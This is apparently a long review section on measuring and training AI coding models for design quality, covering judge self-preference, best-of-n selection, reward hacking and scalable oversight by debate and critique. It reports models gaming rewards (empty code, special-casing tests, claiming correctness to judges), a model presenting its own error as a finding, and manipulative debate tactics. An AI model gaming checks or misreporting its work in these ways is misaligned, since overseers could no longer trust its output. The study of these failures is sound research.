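An AI judge may also favour its own model's output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and that greater capability could make the bias worse. This matters for benchmarks like FrontierCode, whose launch post doesn't name the language model that grades design. If the grader belongs to the same family as a model being evaluated, that model could have an advantage on the criteria that tests can't check.

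A model that often picks its own work isn't necessarily a biased judge, because its work may be better. Suppose experts prefer a model's design to a human one in 60 of 100 pairs, and the same model, acting as judge, picks its own design in 80. Even if it agrees with the experts on all 60, it also picks its own design in 20 of the 40 pairs where they preferred the human one. The bias shows up in those 40 pairs, and finding them requires a separate judgment of quality.

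In the October 2026 round of its tests, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its everyday work, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Mantell and Stewart report that each model got about as much context as a new employee would and had one attempt per task. Staff graded the results by hand against a rubric. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average.

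Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against taking this to mean that the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier criteria. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Weighting all criteria equally would understate the damage done by such a mistake, which is the problem FrontierCode's blockers are meant to solve. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples to follow, while a human designer produced a simple one.

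For a later round that included newer models, Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability.

Epoch's staff set the standard and did the grading, so they may have favoured work in their own house style. Some of the models' failures could be differences of taste, especially in graphic design. Taste doesn't explain the output-limit case, where GPT-6 Astra mistook its own error for a result. The study also didn't test software architecture, so it is only indirect evidence about how a model would judge the way it had divided a program into files.

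Using a judge from a different company should reduce self-preference, but models with similar training may still share the same mistakes and tastes. A project can check the judge's choices against those of maintainers who compare the same pairs of designs without knowing who wrote them, looking separately at pairs that include a design by the judge's own model. If the judge agrees with the maintainers on 70% of 50 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 320 pairs.

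## Optimising AI models for a design score

A score can match maintainers' judgments of ordinary code and still be a poor target for an AI model. Function length, for example, gives some information about the design of human-written code, but a model rewarded for short functions can split a long one into ten arbitrary pieces without improving the design.

Developers can use a score in two main ways. In best-of-n, a model writes n drafts and the developers keep the one that scores highest. In reinforcement learning, they train the model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Best-of-n is easier to analyse, and it gives a rough idea of how useful a weak score is.

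### Choosing the best of n drafts

Suppose a model writes several drafts for one task, and the drafts' scores and true quality are jointly normally distributed with correlation ρ. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give the expected gain from keeping the highest-scoring draft, in standard deviations of quality:

$$\text{expected gain} = \rho \times \mathbb{E}[\text{highest of } n \text{ standard normal draws}]$$

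The proof splits each draft's quality into a part proportional to its score and a remainder unrelated to the score. Picking the highest-scoring draft raises the first part, but the remainder still averages zero because the choice did not depend on it.

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 drafts would therefore raise quality by 1.77 standard deviations, to about the 96th percentile of drafts, if the score correlated perfectly with quality. With a correlation of 0.3, the gain would be 0.53 standard deviations, to about the 70th percentile. The chosen draft's score rises by 1.77 standard deviations in both cases, so a team that watched only the weak score would overestimate its progress more than threefold.

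| Expected gain in quality | 2 drafts | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect score | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.83 |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Correlation of 0.3, with a loophole in 1% of drafts | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.06 |

Generating more drafts is an inefficient way to make up for a weak score. If the score has a correlation of 0.3 with design quality, using it to pick the best of about 21 drafts gives the same gain as picking the better of two with a perfect score.

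The correlation that matters is the one among drafts of the same task. Like agreement between reviewers, it is probably lower among those drafts than across a whole project, because the drafts are more alike.

Real scores can do better or worse than the formula predicts. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's tests, a score with a correlation of about 0.50 achieved only 32% of what a perfect score did with 4,096 drafts. In another, AI judges with a correlation of about 0.12 achieved 74% with 32 drafts because they were good at picking out the top candidates. Both tests concerned whether small programs worked, and design has no equally clear standard.

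### When more selection lowers quality

The formula's prediction that more drafts always help a little fails if the score has a loophole. The last row of the table shows a case where one draft in 100 gets the maximum score through a trick unrelated to design, and these drafts are of average quality. With 16 drafts, there is a 15% chance that at least one uses the trick. With 256, the chance is 92%, and the gain almost disappears. If the trick also made the code worse, the chosen draft could be worse than an average one.

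Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Suppose a score is true quality plus an independent error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are not very rare, and quality is not heavy-tailed, an extremely high score is most likely due to an extreme error. As the required score rises, the outputs that reach it become no better on average than unselected ones. With sufficiently light-tailed errors, quality keeps improving.

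Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, but Kwa and colleagues show that this doesn't reliably solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed. The two reward models they tested (models trained to predict people's ratings) appeared to be light-tailed, which is reassuring. But the reassuring half of the theory also requires errors to be independent of quality, and they think real errors probably are not.

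Reinforcement learning also changes what the model writes. If a trick appears in 1% of drafts and earns the highest reward, training will make it more common. A correlation measured on the model's earlier code may then no longer hold. When Reddy and Karmakar trained a model against a fixed reward model, the predicted score kept rising while the programs' success fell by 90%. Updating the reward model with real test results for 10% of the outputs preserved six times as much of that success. Design quality can't be tested as quickly, because the cost of later changes takes time to appear.

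### Training on an analyser's reports

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, tried rewarding code quality directly. Their method, REAL, combines a static analyser with unit tests. For maintainability, the analyser was MyPy, which checks Python code for missing or inconsistent type annotations (labels for the kind of data a function takes and returns). The quality reward was 1 if the analyser found no problems and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward was the share of tests the program passed.

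In early experiments with a security dataset, the researchers used the quality reward alone. The model learned to produce empty code or comments, which contain nothing for an analyser to object to. They later compared the different rewards on 519 programming problems, with these results for the smallest and largest models:

| Reward used in training | Smallest model: works / no warnings / both | Largest model: works / no warnings / both |
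|---|---|---|
| None | 20% / 22% / 5% | 59% / 16% / 11% |
| Tests only | 25% / 17% / 8% | 67% / 15% / 12% |
| Analyser only | 4% / 99.8% / 4% | 56% / 94% / 54% |
| Both | 31% / 96% / 29% | 67% / 92% / 62% |

Trained on the analyser reward alone, the smallest model almost stopped producing working programs. The largest lost only about 3 percentage points of correctness, perhaps because it could already solve many of the problems and adding annotations was an easy way to earn the reward. A quality-only reward is risky, but it doesn't always lead to empty code.

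The models learned to satisfy MyPy, but type checking covers only a narrow part of maintainability. The scattered payment program, for example, could have perfect type annotations in all five files. Yao and colleagues also evaluated the models with the same analyser they had trained them on, so the results don't establish whether a developer would find the code easier to change. A programmer can silence many MyPy warnings by giving all values the type "Any", which makes MyPy accept any use of them. The researchers don't report whether their models did this.

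### What a correctness reward leaves open

REAL adds the two rewards together:

$$\text{reward} = \alpha \times \text{quality} + (1 - \alpha) \times \text{correctness}$$

If tests and quality are weighted equally, a function that does nothing and triggers no warnings earns 0.5, the same as a function that passes every test but lacks one annotation. One solution is to give the quality reward only to programs that pass their tests, so the empty function earns nothing. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends a similar condition for rewards based on preferences. However, a model that rarely passes the tests would seldom learn anything about quality.

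Such a condition stops the model from earning a quality reward without doing the job, but the model can still write code that works only for the tests. Suppose the payment program's tests always refund 100 euros. A function that returns 100 whatever the customer paid would pass, and it would be short, simple and free of warnings. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) cites a benchmark built to detect this kind of special-casing, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks. Hidden tests with other amounts would catch the refund function, but they would miss code that works for every amount and repeats the payment types in five files.

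### A comparison at equal budgets

Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving AI-written code and then retested some of the techniques under the same conditions. Only 70 of the studies measured any aspect of quality other than the one their technique targeted. Many studies also compared a technique that calls the model several times against a single attempt, which makes it hard to tell whether the technique or the extra calls helped.

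In the main experiment, Kadam compared ten techniques on four models, giving each technique the same number of model calls. The baseline was best-of-n, which discarded drafts that failed the public tests and ranked the rest by their analyser warnings. Another technique was an analyser feedback loop. Each round, it showed the model up to three warnings, prompted it for a revision, and kept the revision only if it passed the public tests and had fewer warnings.

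The table shows results on readability and maintainability tasks with a budget of four calls. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, scored code from 1 to 5, with an adjustment for length.

| Model | Issues per 1,000 lines: one attempt / best-of-4 / loop | Judge's score: one attempt / best-of-4 / loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 / 15.3 / 7.8 | 4.30 / 4.73 / 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 / 21.8 / 11.3 | 3.55 / 3.92 / 3.75 |
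| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 / 19.2 / 10.2 | 3.74 / 4.48 / 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 / 20.7 / 10.8 | 3.96 / 4.27 / 3.84 |

The loop left about half as many issues as best-of-4, but the judge scored its code lower for all four models. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored it lower for three. Almost all of the loop's clear advantages were in the analysers' own counts. The exception was a complexity measure, on which the loop did better than best-of-4 for one model and worse for another.

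The judge's score was higher with the loop than with a single attempt on three models and lower on one, so the loop didn't necessarily make the code worse. But writing four drafts and choosing one was a better use of four calls.

Kadam and a colleague also rated several hundred outputs without knowing which technique or model had produced them. On a five-point scale, they scored the loop's code an average of 0.14 points lower than best-of-4's, with a margin of error of 0.26, so any improvement was probably no more than 0.12 points. Across a sample of 440 outputs from all the techniques, those with fewer issues tended to get higher ratings from Kadam (a rank correlation of −0.81). Yet halving the number of issues with the loop didn't produce a matching improvement in the ratings.

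The loop and best-of-4 produced different results even though both used the same analysers. This may be because, among four independent drafts, the one with the fewest warnings tends to be better in other ways too, whereas in the loop the model can remove the particular warnings it is shown and leave everything else alone. Kadam didn't test this explanation.

Reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the tests without any warnings did somewhat better. Kadam tried it on the two Gemma models, drawing four drafts from each trained model. It reduced issues by about a third compared with best-of-4 on the untrained models. The judge's score rose clearly on one model and hardly changed on the other, and the human raters found no clear difference. The reward didn't lead to empty code. After training, the larger Gemma model solved fewer problems on an older coding benchmark, but not in programming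 contests held after the models' training data ended.

Kadam then used Gemma 4 31B to compare best-of-n with 66 published techniques, including the most-cited ones and recent ones that had reported large gains. On the main measure of what each technique was meant to improve, 1 of the 66 beat best-of-n by more than the 95% margin of error, 22 did worse by more than that margin, and 43 fell within it. One or two such wins would be expected by chance in this many comparisons. Most of the techniques improved on a single attempt, which suggests that much of their reported benefit came from using more model calls.

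These results don't show that 65 techniques don't work. Only 15 of the 66 targeted readability or maintainability; the others targeted security or speed. For those 15, the main measure was a score from Pylint, one of the analysers that best-of-n used to rank its drafts, which gave best-of-n an advantage. Many of the margins of error were also wide enough to hide a modest benefit. Kadam reimplemented or adapted all the techniques, though 48 of the 52 that could be checked came within 5% of a published result.

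The main experiment has other limits. It matched the number of calls but not the amount of text, and the loop often stopped before using its full budget. The raters all worked at Kadam's company. Most importantly for design, the maintainability tasks were mostly small, so the results provide little evidence about how well a model divides a large program into files.

### Training against rubrics

An AI judge with a rubric can reward things that an analyser can't detect. Researchers at Scale AI used such judges to train models to answer medical and science questions (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*). They trained with either a weak or a strong judge, then had a panel of three more capable models grade the same answers with the same rubrics.

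They measured how often the whole panel disagreed when the training judge had just begun to mark a criterion as met. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a criterion. In code, a judge might similarly give full credit for "handles payment types in one place and documents how to add another" when the agent had only written the documentation.

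On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end, while the other peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain. Better judging therefore produced some real progress. But when other AI judges compared whole answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model's answers even to those of the model trained with the strong judge. That model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, which encouraged longer answers with more claims. A design rubric that mainly lists desirable features could likewise encourage a model to add unnecessary code.

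*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger gap in medical consultations. Training raised the coverage score by five points but lowered appropriateness, which the reward did not include, by 28. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), some models learned to state that their answers were correct, and the judge could give them high scores for it. The researchers countered this by having the judge quote the text that met each content criterion. For code, a project could require the judge to cite the relevant lines, so that a comment praising the design would not raise the score.

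There is less evidence on training models to follow people's preferences about code design. Kadam's review describes CodeUltraFeedback, a dataset of AI preferences. Training on it raised a small model's quality score almost to the level of GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 had both labelled the training data and graded the result. Another technique, FunPRM, improved readability according to three human raters who compared 100 pairs of programs. Their judgment is more independent, but the study was small and FunPRM mainly targets correctness. The rubric experiments suggest that training on preferences could work with a good enough judge, but none of these studies had maintainers check whether a model trained this way divided programs into parts better.

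### Measuring with something training did not use

A team that trains a model on a design score should evaluate it with a different measure, because reusing the score mostly shows that the optimisation worked. The second measure must also differ in substance. Kadam counted issues with SonarQube, but SonarQube included reports from the analysers the loop used, so its counts were only partly independent. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same model family as the training reward detected a smaller loss than judges from other families did.

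The most useful independent measures of design are probably blind comparisons by maintainers and how much work later changes take. Kadam's review mentions a study, MaintainCoder, in which some multi-agent systems scored well on the maintainability index but produced code that often failed after a change in requirements, so a team that relied on the index would have chosen the wrong systems.

Using the second instrument throughout training also helps. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. A constant difference in how generous the judges are can't make one score rise while the other falls, so if that happens, the team should stop and read the outputs. *Rubric Dropout* also tries to prevent this divergence by randomly leaving out some of the rubric's criteria at each step, so that the model never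 trains on exactly the same rubric twice.

However, an independent instrument becomes less reliable each time a team uses it to make a choice. Suppose the team trains 16 equally good versions of a model, and the evaluation has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring version will appear about 3.5 points better than average (1.77 × 2), even though it is no better than the others. This is the best-of-n calculation again, with a correlation of zero.

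Testing the chosen version on new tasks would reveal that mistake, because the random errors would be different, but it would not reveal a bias that the instrument has on every task. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Testing on new tasks addresses only the noise. If the maintainers who compare versions all like detailed comments, the team will gradually select models that write more of them. This can happen even if the maintainers' ratings never enter the training reward. To detect it, the team would need different maintainers or a different kind of measure, such as the time needed for later changes.

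The same applies if a team discovers a problem with its independent judge and adds that judge to the reward. This may improve the training, but the team then needs a new judge for evaluation. Maintainers' time is scarce, so it makes sense to save some of their judgments for the end. A team that can collect 500 blind comparisons might use 300 during development and keep 200 for the version it finally chooses. Those 200 would measure how often maintainers prefer the new model to the old one, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

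## Scalable oversight when the verdict concerns design

Maintainers can judge only a small share of the code that AI agents write, so researchers have proposed several ways to get more out of each judgment. No published experiment appears to have tested debate, decomposition or weak-to-strong training for supervising software design. Researchers have tested AI critiques on maintainability problems, but only in small programs.

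| Method | What the person sees | What the AI adds | What the final verdict must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique | The code and a list of suspected problems | Problems the person might have missed | Which problems are real and serious, and what the list leaves out |
| Debate | Arguments for two opposing answers | Objections to each argument | Which answer is right, however well each side argues |
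| Decomposition | Small questions, or AI answers to them | The split into small questions, and most of the answers | The small answers and how they combine |
| Weak-to-strong training | Easier cases, or cases a weaker judge can label roughly | A stronger model's ability to generalise | The training labels, and whether the skill carries over to hard cases |

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described a form of decomposition in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). Saunders and colleagues studied critiques in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), and Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong generalization in their 2023 paper of that name. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank debate against other oversight methods for agents in production.

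The last column of the table is the hard one for design. Wang and colleagues define the verifiability of an agent's output as how well a person's verdict matches the true one. A test can often supply the true verdict on a bug, but the true verdict on a design depends partly on what happens later and partly on the project's goals.

### Critiques that point out problems

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in small Java and Python programs and had 29 developers review the programs. Most of the problems, such as duplicated code and overlong methods, would make the code harder to change. The developers reviewed some programs unaided, some with a review by GPT-4, and some with a review that listed every planted problem.

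The developers kept 89% of the points GPT-4 had raised. With its help they found more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found did not increase. Even the complete list of problems saved them no time, because they still had to check each point against the code. They also tended to search only the parts of the code that the AI review flagged.

That last habit could help or hurt in the payment program. A comment that four other files also list the payment types directs the reviewer to the right place, while a complaint about a long function in the refund file may keep the reviewer there. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and none of the programs had more than 528 lines, so the results are weak evidence of how current critics would do on a large system.

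Scientific papers offer a more recent test of critique without an answer key. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate whether 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* journals were correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on the three combined, against 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The comparison is probably biased toward the AI reviewers, because they could make at most five points per paper, while human reviewers made nearly nine on average. A reviewer with a five-point limit will tend to drop the weakest points.

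Criticisms from two AI reviewers also overlapped in 21% of comparisons, while criticisms from two people overlapped in 3%. Three AI critics will therefore raise a narrower range of issues with a design than three people would, and a project shouldn't treat the same objection from all three AI critics as independent support.

Critiques can make human judges agree without making them more accurate. In a small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have given all four people the same useful facts, or it may have anchored them to its assessment. With so few people, the narrower spread could also be due to chance.

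A team could distinguish between these explanations by writing two accurate critiques of the same design that emphasize different points, then giving each to a different group of reviewers. If ratings are similar within each group but differ between the groups, the critiques are swaying the reviewers. Asking developers whether they like a tool wouldn't reveal this. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at WirelessCar mostly preferred AI-led reviews, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

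### Debates about questions with known answers

Debate is supposed to help because a false answer should be harder to defend when an opponent is looking for its flaws. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and ten unfamiliar scientific topics. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half of the judges started with a mistaken view of the topic.

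Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The best result, 65.3%, came from weighting the votes of groups of judges.

These are modest successes, since guessing would be right half the time. The percentages for debate match 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92, which puts the final accuracy between about 48% and 68%. Debate finished 9 points ahead of the single adviser, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so the evidence that it beats a single adviser is weaker than the evidence that it corrected judges' mistakes. When judges answered a different question on the same topic afterwards, the improvement was not statistically significant, so a debate about one part of a program might not improve anyone's judgment of another part.

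AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. *SLMJury* (2026) also found that no debate among small models was better than the strongest model in it at judging whether answers were correct.

Carro and colleagues note that earlier experiments found clearer benefits when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Code review is often similar, as when a maintainer has read only the refund file.

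Skilled rhetoric can also win debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as jargon, padding or fallacies. The researchers applied these styles equally to the right and wrong sides. The styles shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

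Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so the figure doesn't apply to rhetoric in general. But training would select in a similar way, because a debater rewarded for winning will repeat whatever has worked.

Questions about culprits and scientific facts have answers that the researchers could look up. *SWE-Debate* (2025) applies debate to software, but its agents argue about where a fault lies, a question that also has an answer.

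### A debate about the payment program

Suppose one AI system argues for the central version and another for the scattered one, with a maintainer as judge. The case for the central version rests on three claims:

- Adding a payment type to the scattered version takes edits to five files.
- The shop is likely to add payment types.
- Flexibility is worth the extra complexity now.

The maintainer can check the claim about five files by having an agent add gift cards to a copy of the program and looking at which files changed. The trial needs tests for all five functions, because an agent that forgot refunds would edit only four files and appear to refute the claim. Debate is useful because the opponent has a reason to find such a gap. The debaters should also have to point to specific lines of code. *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (2025) found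 that AI-written reasons for design decisions typically lacked the concrete code examples that experts gave.

Experiments on the code cannot establish that new payment types are likely. The debaters can produce the shop's product plan, its past changes or a competitor's decision to accept gift cards, and the maintainer can check that these are genuine. One well-informed person may still put the chance of a new payment type within a year at 60% and another at 90%.

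Researchers can test debate on forecasts because the outcomes eventually become known. Judges would state a probability before and after each debate, and a year later the researchers would score both by squared error. If the shop did add a payment type, a forecast of 90% would have an error of 0.01 and one of 60% an error of 0.16. If it didn't, the errors would be 0.81 and 0.36. One shop would prove very little, but scores from a few hundred projects would show whether debate improved the forecasts.

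Whether flexibility is worth the complexity depends on priorities. Suppose the central version takes 6 more hours to build than the scattered one and saves 4 hours each time the shop adds a payment type. Two developers agree on those figures, and both expect two additions, for a total saving of 8 hours. One values an hour now and an hour later equally, so she prefers the central version. The other wants to open the shop before Christmas and counts an hour before the opening as worth two afterwards. For him, the extra 6 hours of building are equivalent to 12 later hours, which is more than the 8 saved, so he prefers the scattered version.

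A debate could show both sides exactly where they disagree, though more facts about the code won't make them agree. The central version is better if an hour before the opening is worth less than about 1.33 hours afterwards (8/6). The shop's owner can decide whether it is, which is much easier than deciding which program is better designed.

Forcing the debate to have a winner would hide the fact that developers judge designs by different priorities. A debater could win by guessing which developer was judging and appealing to that person's priorities, and a model trained on many such verdicts would learn to do so.

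Some disputes mix forecasts and priorities. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a focus group could not settle whether maintainability still matters if AI can rewrite entire systems. To answer that for the payment program, the shop would have to forecast whether an agent could rewrite it cheaply and safely next year, and decide, based on its priorities, how much risk to accept in relying on that forecast.

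### What weak reviewers can check

Experiments on reviewing AI-written code support the distinction between testable and untestable claims. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, call a disputed requirement "groundable" if the reviewer can settle it with an independent check. They asked older or smaller models to accept or reject GPT-5.4's attempts to resolve issues in real projects.

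Most of the faulty changes left something out. In one, the agent had to make Django reject values other than true and false. It wrote a check, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so 1 still got through. A reviewer who reads only the change sees nothing obviously wrong.

The table shows how GPT-4.1 did as a reviewer on 122 changes, and how a system that could work without the official tests did on 121 of them.

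| Reviewer's evidence | Faulty changes rejected | Good changes wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, with organised but unchecked notes | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1, with the official test results | 100% | 0% |
| Automatic checks, then a small model for unresolved cases | 76% | 66% |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the official tests also defined which changes were faulty, so GPT-4.1 only had to read the result correctly. Some smaller models occasionally reported a failure when the evidence showed that the tests had passed.

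The system in the last row wrote its own tests and kept only those that failed on the original code. Changes that failed such a test were faulty 82% of the time. Changes accepted because they passed were good only 30% of the time, compared with about 26% of all changes. Most of the wrong rejections were made by the small model, after the automatic checks had given no clear result.

Guo and colleagues studied correctness, so their figures don't transfer to design. But the claim about five files is groundable in their sense, and a weak reviewer could probably judge it well after a trial edit. A stronger reviewer might forecast the shop's plans better, but no reviewer could settle the owner's priorities by running a check.

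### Smaller questions and easier training cases

Decomposition is particularly weak for reviewing design because it can miss problems in how the parts relate. The obvious way to split up a review of the scattered payment program is to ask about one file at a time. Each file is short and readable, so every answer is favourable, and nobody asks whether the files repeat one another. The review also needs questions that span files, and choosing those questions takes some of the expertise that decomposition was meant to make unnecessary.

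*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises two related problems with using AI agents for AI safety research, where experts may disagree and no clear criteria exist. Some of the smaller questions will still need judgment, so decomposition helps only if people judge them better than the original question. The answers may also share an assumption. For example, ten reports could each describe a different advantage of the central version, with every advantage depending on the shop adding payment types. If it doesn't add them, all ten reports are wrong.

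Missing results can also go unnoticed when they are left out of a total. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform that AI agents wrote and reviewed for an operator with no software training. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If 5 of 100 checks never ran and the other 95 passed, the report would show 100%. Other monitors confirmed steps in the backup process without establishing that a usable backup existed. Delegating the review shifted part of the oversight problem to judging what each reviewing agent had actually looked at, which the operator still had to do.

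Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that sampling a few human judgments is enough to oversee computations whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the judgments change. Suppose a verdict combines 1,000 small judgments, and changing up to 5% of them can't alter it. To pass off a false verdict, an AI system must then misreport more than 50 judgments. A person who rechecks 60 at random has at least a 95% chance of finding a misreported one. Debate can work with less checking, but only by assuming that one debater is truthful.

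Verdicts on design often lack this property. In the payment example, changing one answer (how much an hour before the opening is worth) reverses the decision. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a line of work in which human judgments define what is correct. This approach works well for priorities if one person has the authority to set them. But if two maintainers disagree, the same protocol could produce opposite verdicts, each faithful to one maintainer's judgments.

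Weak-to-strong training avoids asking people about the hard cases at all. Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and measured how much of the possible improvement survived:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 70% when trained on the weak model's labels and 80% when trained on correct ones. The strong model trained on weak labels has then recovered half of the gap. Nobody can calculate this fraction for design without a set of correct labels. The strong model may also learn the weak model's mistakes, such as marking code down for having long files.

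A team could instead train on small programs, where follow-on tasks give some evidence of how hard each design is to change, and hope that the skill carries over to large systems. Bowkis and colleagues point out that, without a reliable theory of how models generalise, someone still has to evaluate the hard task to find out whether the skill carried over.

### What disagreement costs

Experts who often disagree can still share some standards. This partly answers the objection that none of these methods can work when experts disagree, because there is no correct verdict to recover. Kim and colleagues cite the example of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where two committees independently reviewed the same sample of papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If committees accept a quarter of submissions, that share would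 have been about three quarters had their verdicts been unrelated.

When disagreement is mostly random, it makes oversight expensive. Suppose maintainers accept 68% of changes, as they did with previously merged human code in METR's experiment, and a project wants to notice if a new AI model brings this down to 58%. Using the usual standards, the project would detect a real fall of that size 80% of the time, and would raise a false alarm in 5% of comparisons where nothing had changed. The number of reviews needed in each group is approximately:

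$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times [p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.218 + 0.244)}{0.01} \approx 360$$

That is 720 reviews in total, about twice as many as METR's four maintainers carried out. Detecting a fall to 63% would take about 1,400 reviews per group, while detecting a fall to 48% would take about 90. These figures hold only if the reviews are independent. If a few maintainers do all the reviewing, each should judge changes from both groups, so that one person's strictness isn't mistaken for a difference between the models.

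Random errors by reviewers account for much of the number of reviews needed. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 20% of good changes and wrongly accept 20% of bad ones. If the share of good changes falls from 80% to about 63%, the acceptance rate falls only from 68% to 58%. Reviewers who made no mistakes would see the whole 17-point fall and would need only about 110 reviews per group to detect it.

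### Ways of living with disagreement

Comparing two designs may be easier than rating one. Mäntylä's results on method length hinted at this, but none of the studies covered so far tests it directly on whole designs.

Comparisons also have a statistical advantage when both designs are for the same task. Some tasks are awkward however well someone does them, and a comparison removes that effect. Suppose the task accounts for half of the variation in reviewers' opinions, and opinions follow a normal distribution. With the fall from 68% to 58%, reviewers would then prefer the old model's design in about 60% of pairs. Detecting that preference takes about 180 pairs, so reviewers read 360 designs instead of 720. If the task made no difference, it would take about 350 pairs, or 700 designs, which saves almost no reading. A comparison also can't show that both designs are bad.

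Even experts who disagree about everything else may recognize gross failures, but the evidence is mixed. Both of Simula's experts placed System B, which took the most work to change, in the bottom half. However, they also ranked System A first, and it came third in practice.

*Using LLMs to Evaluate Architecture Documents* (Elberzhager, Gerbershagen and Ginkel, 2026) compared AI ratings of two documents with two architects' ratings and found closer agreement on the better document. If bad work were easy to recognise, one might expect the opposite. But with only two documents, two architects and old models, this is very limited evidence. A serious fault can also be hard to see because something is missing. In Guo and colleagues' study, a small model that saw only the changed code accepted all nine faulty changes that had left something out.

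An organisation can also settle differences in priorities by setting its own standard. Schnappinger and colleagues found fewer large disagreements within one company than overall, but no similar drop in other groups. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that design documents, records of past decisions and dedicated architecture reviews protect a system's overall design better than inspecting each change does. That is plausible for the payment program, where a written decision that "all payment types go in one file" would let any reviewer reject the scattered version.

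These studies did not test whether such documents make reviewers agree more about large designs, and even a standard that reviewers share can be wrong. The documents also might not be enough for AI agents. When Yu and colleagues gave agents the relevant rules from past reviews, the share of changes with a violation fell by only a few percentage points.

### Why bias is worse than noise in training

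Judging every change equally strictly does little harm when a project compares two groups of changes, because the strictness affects both groups. A bias towards a feature the AI can control is more dangerous, especially when a model is trained on the verdicts.

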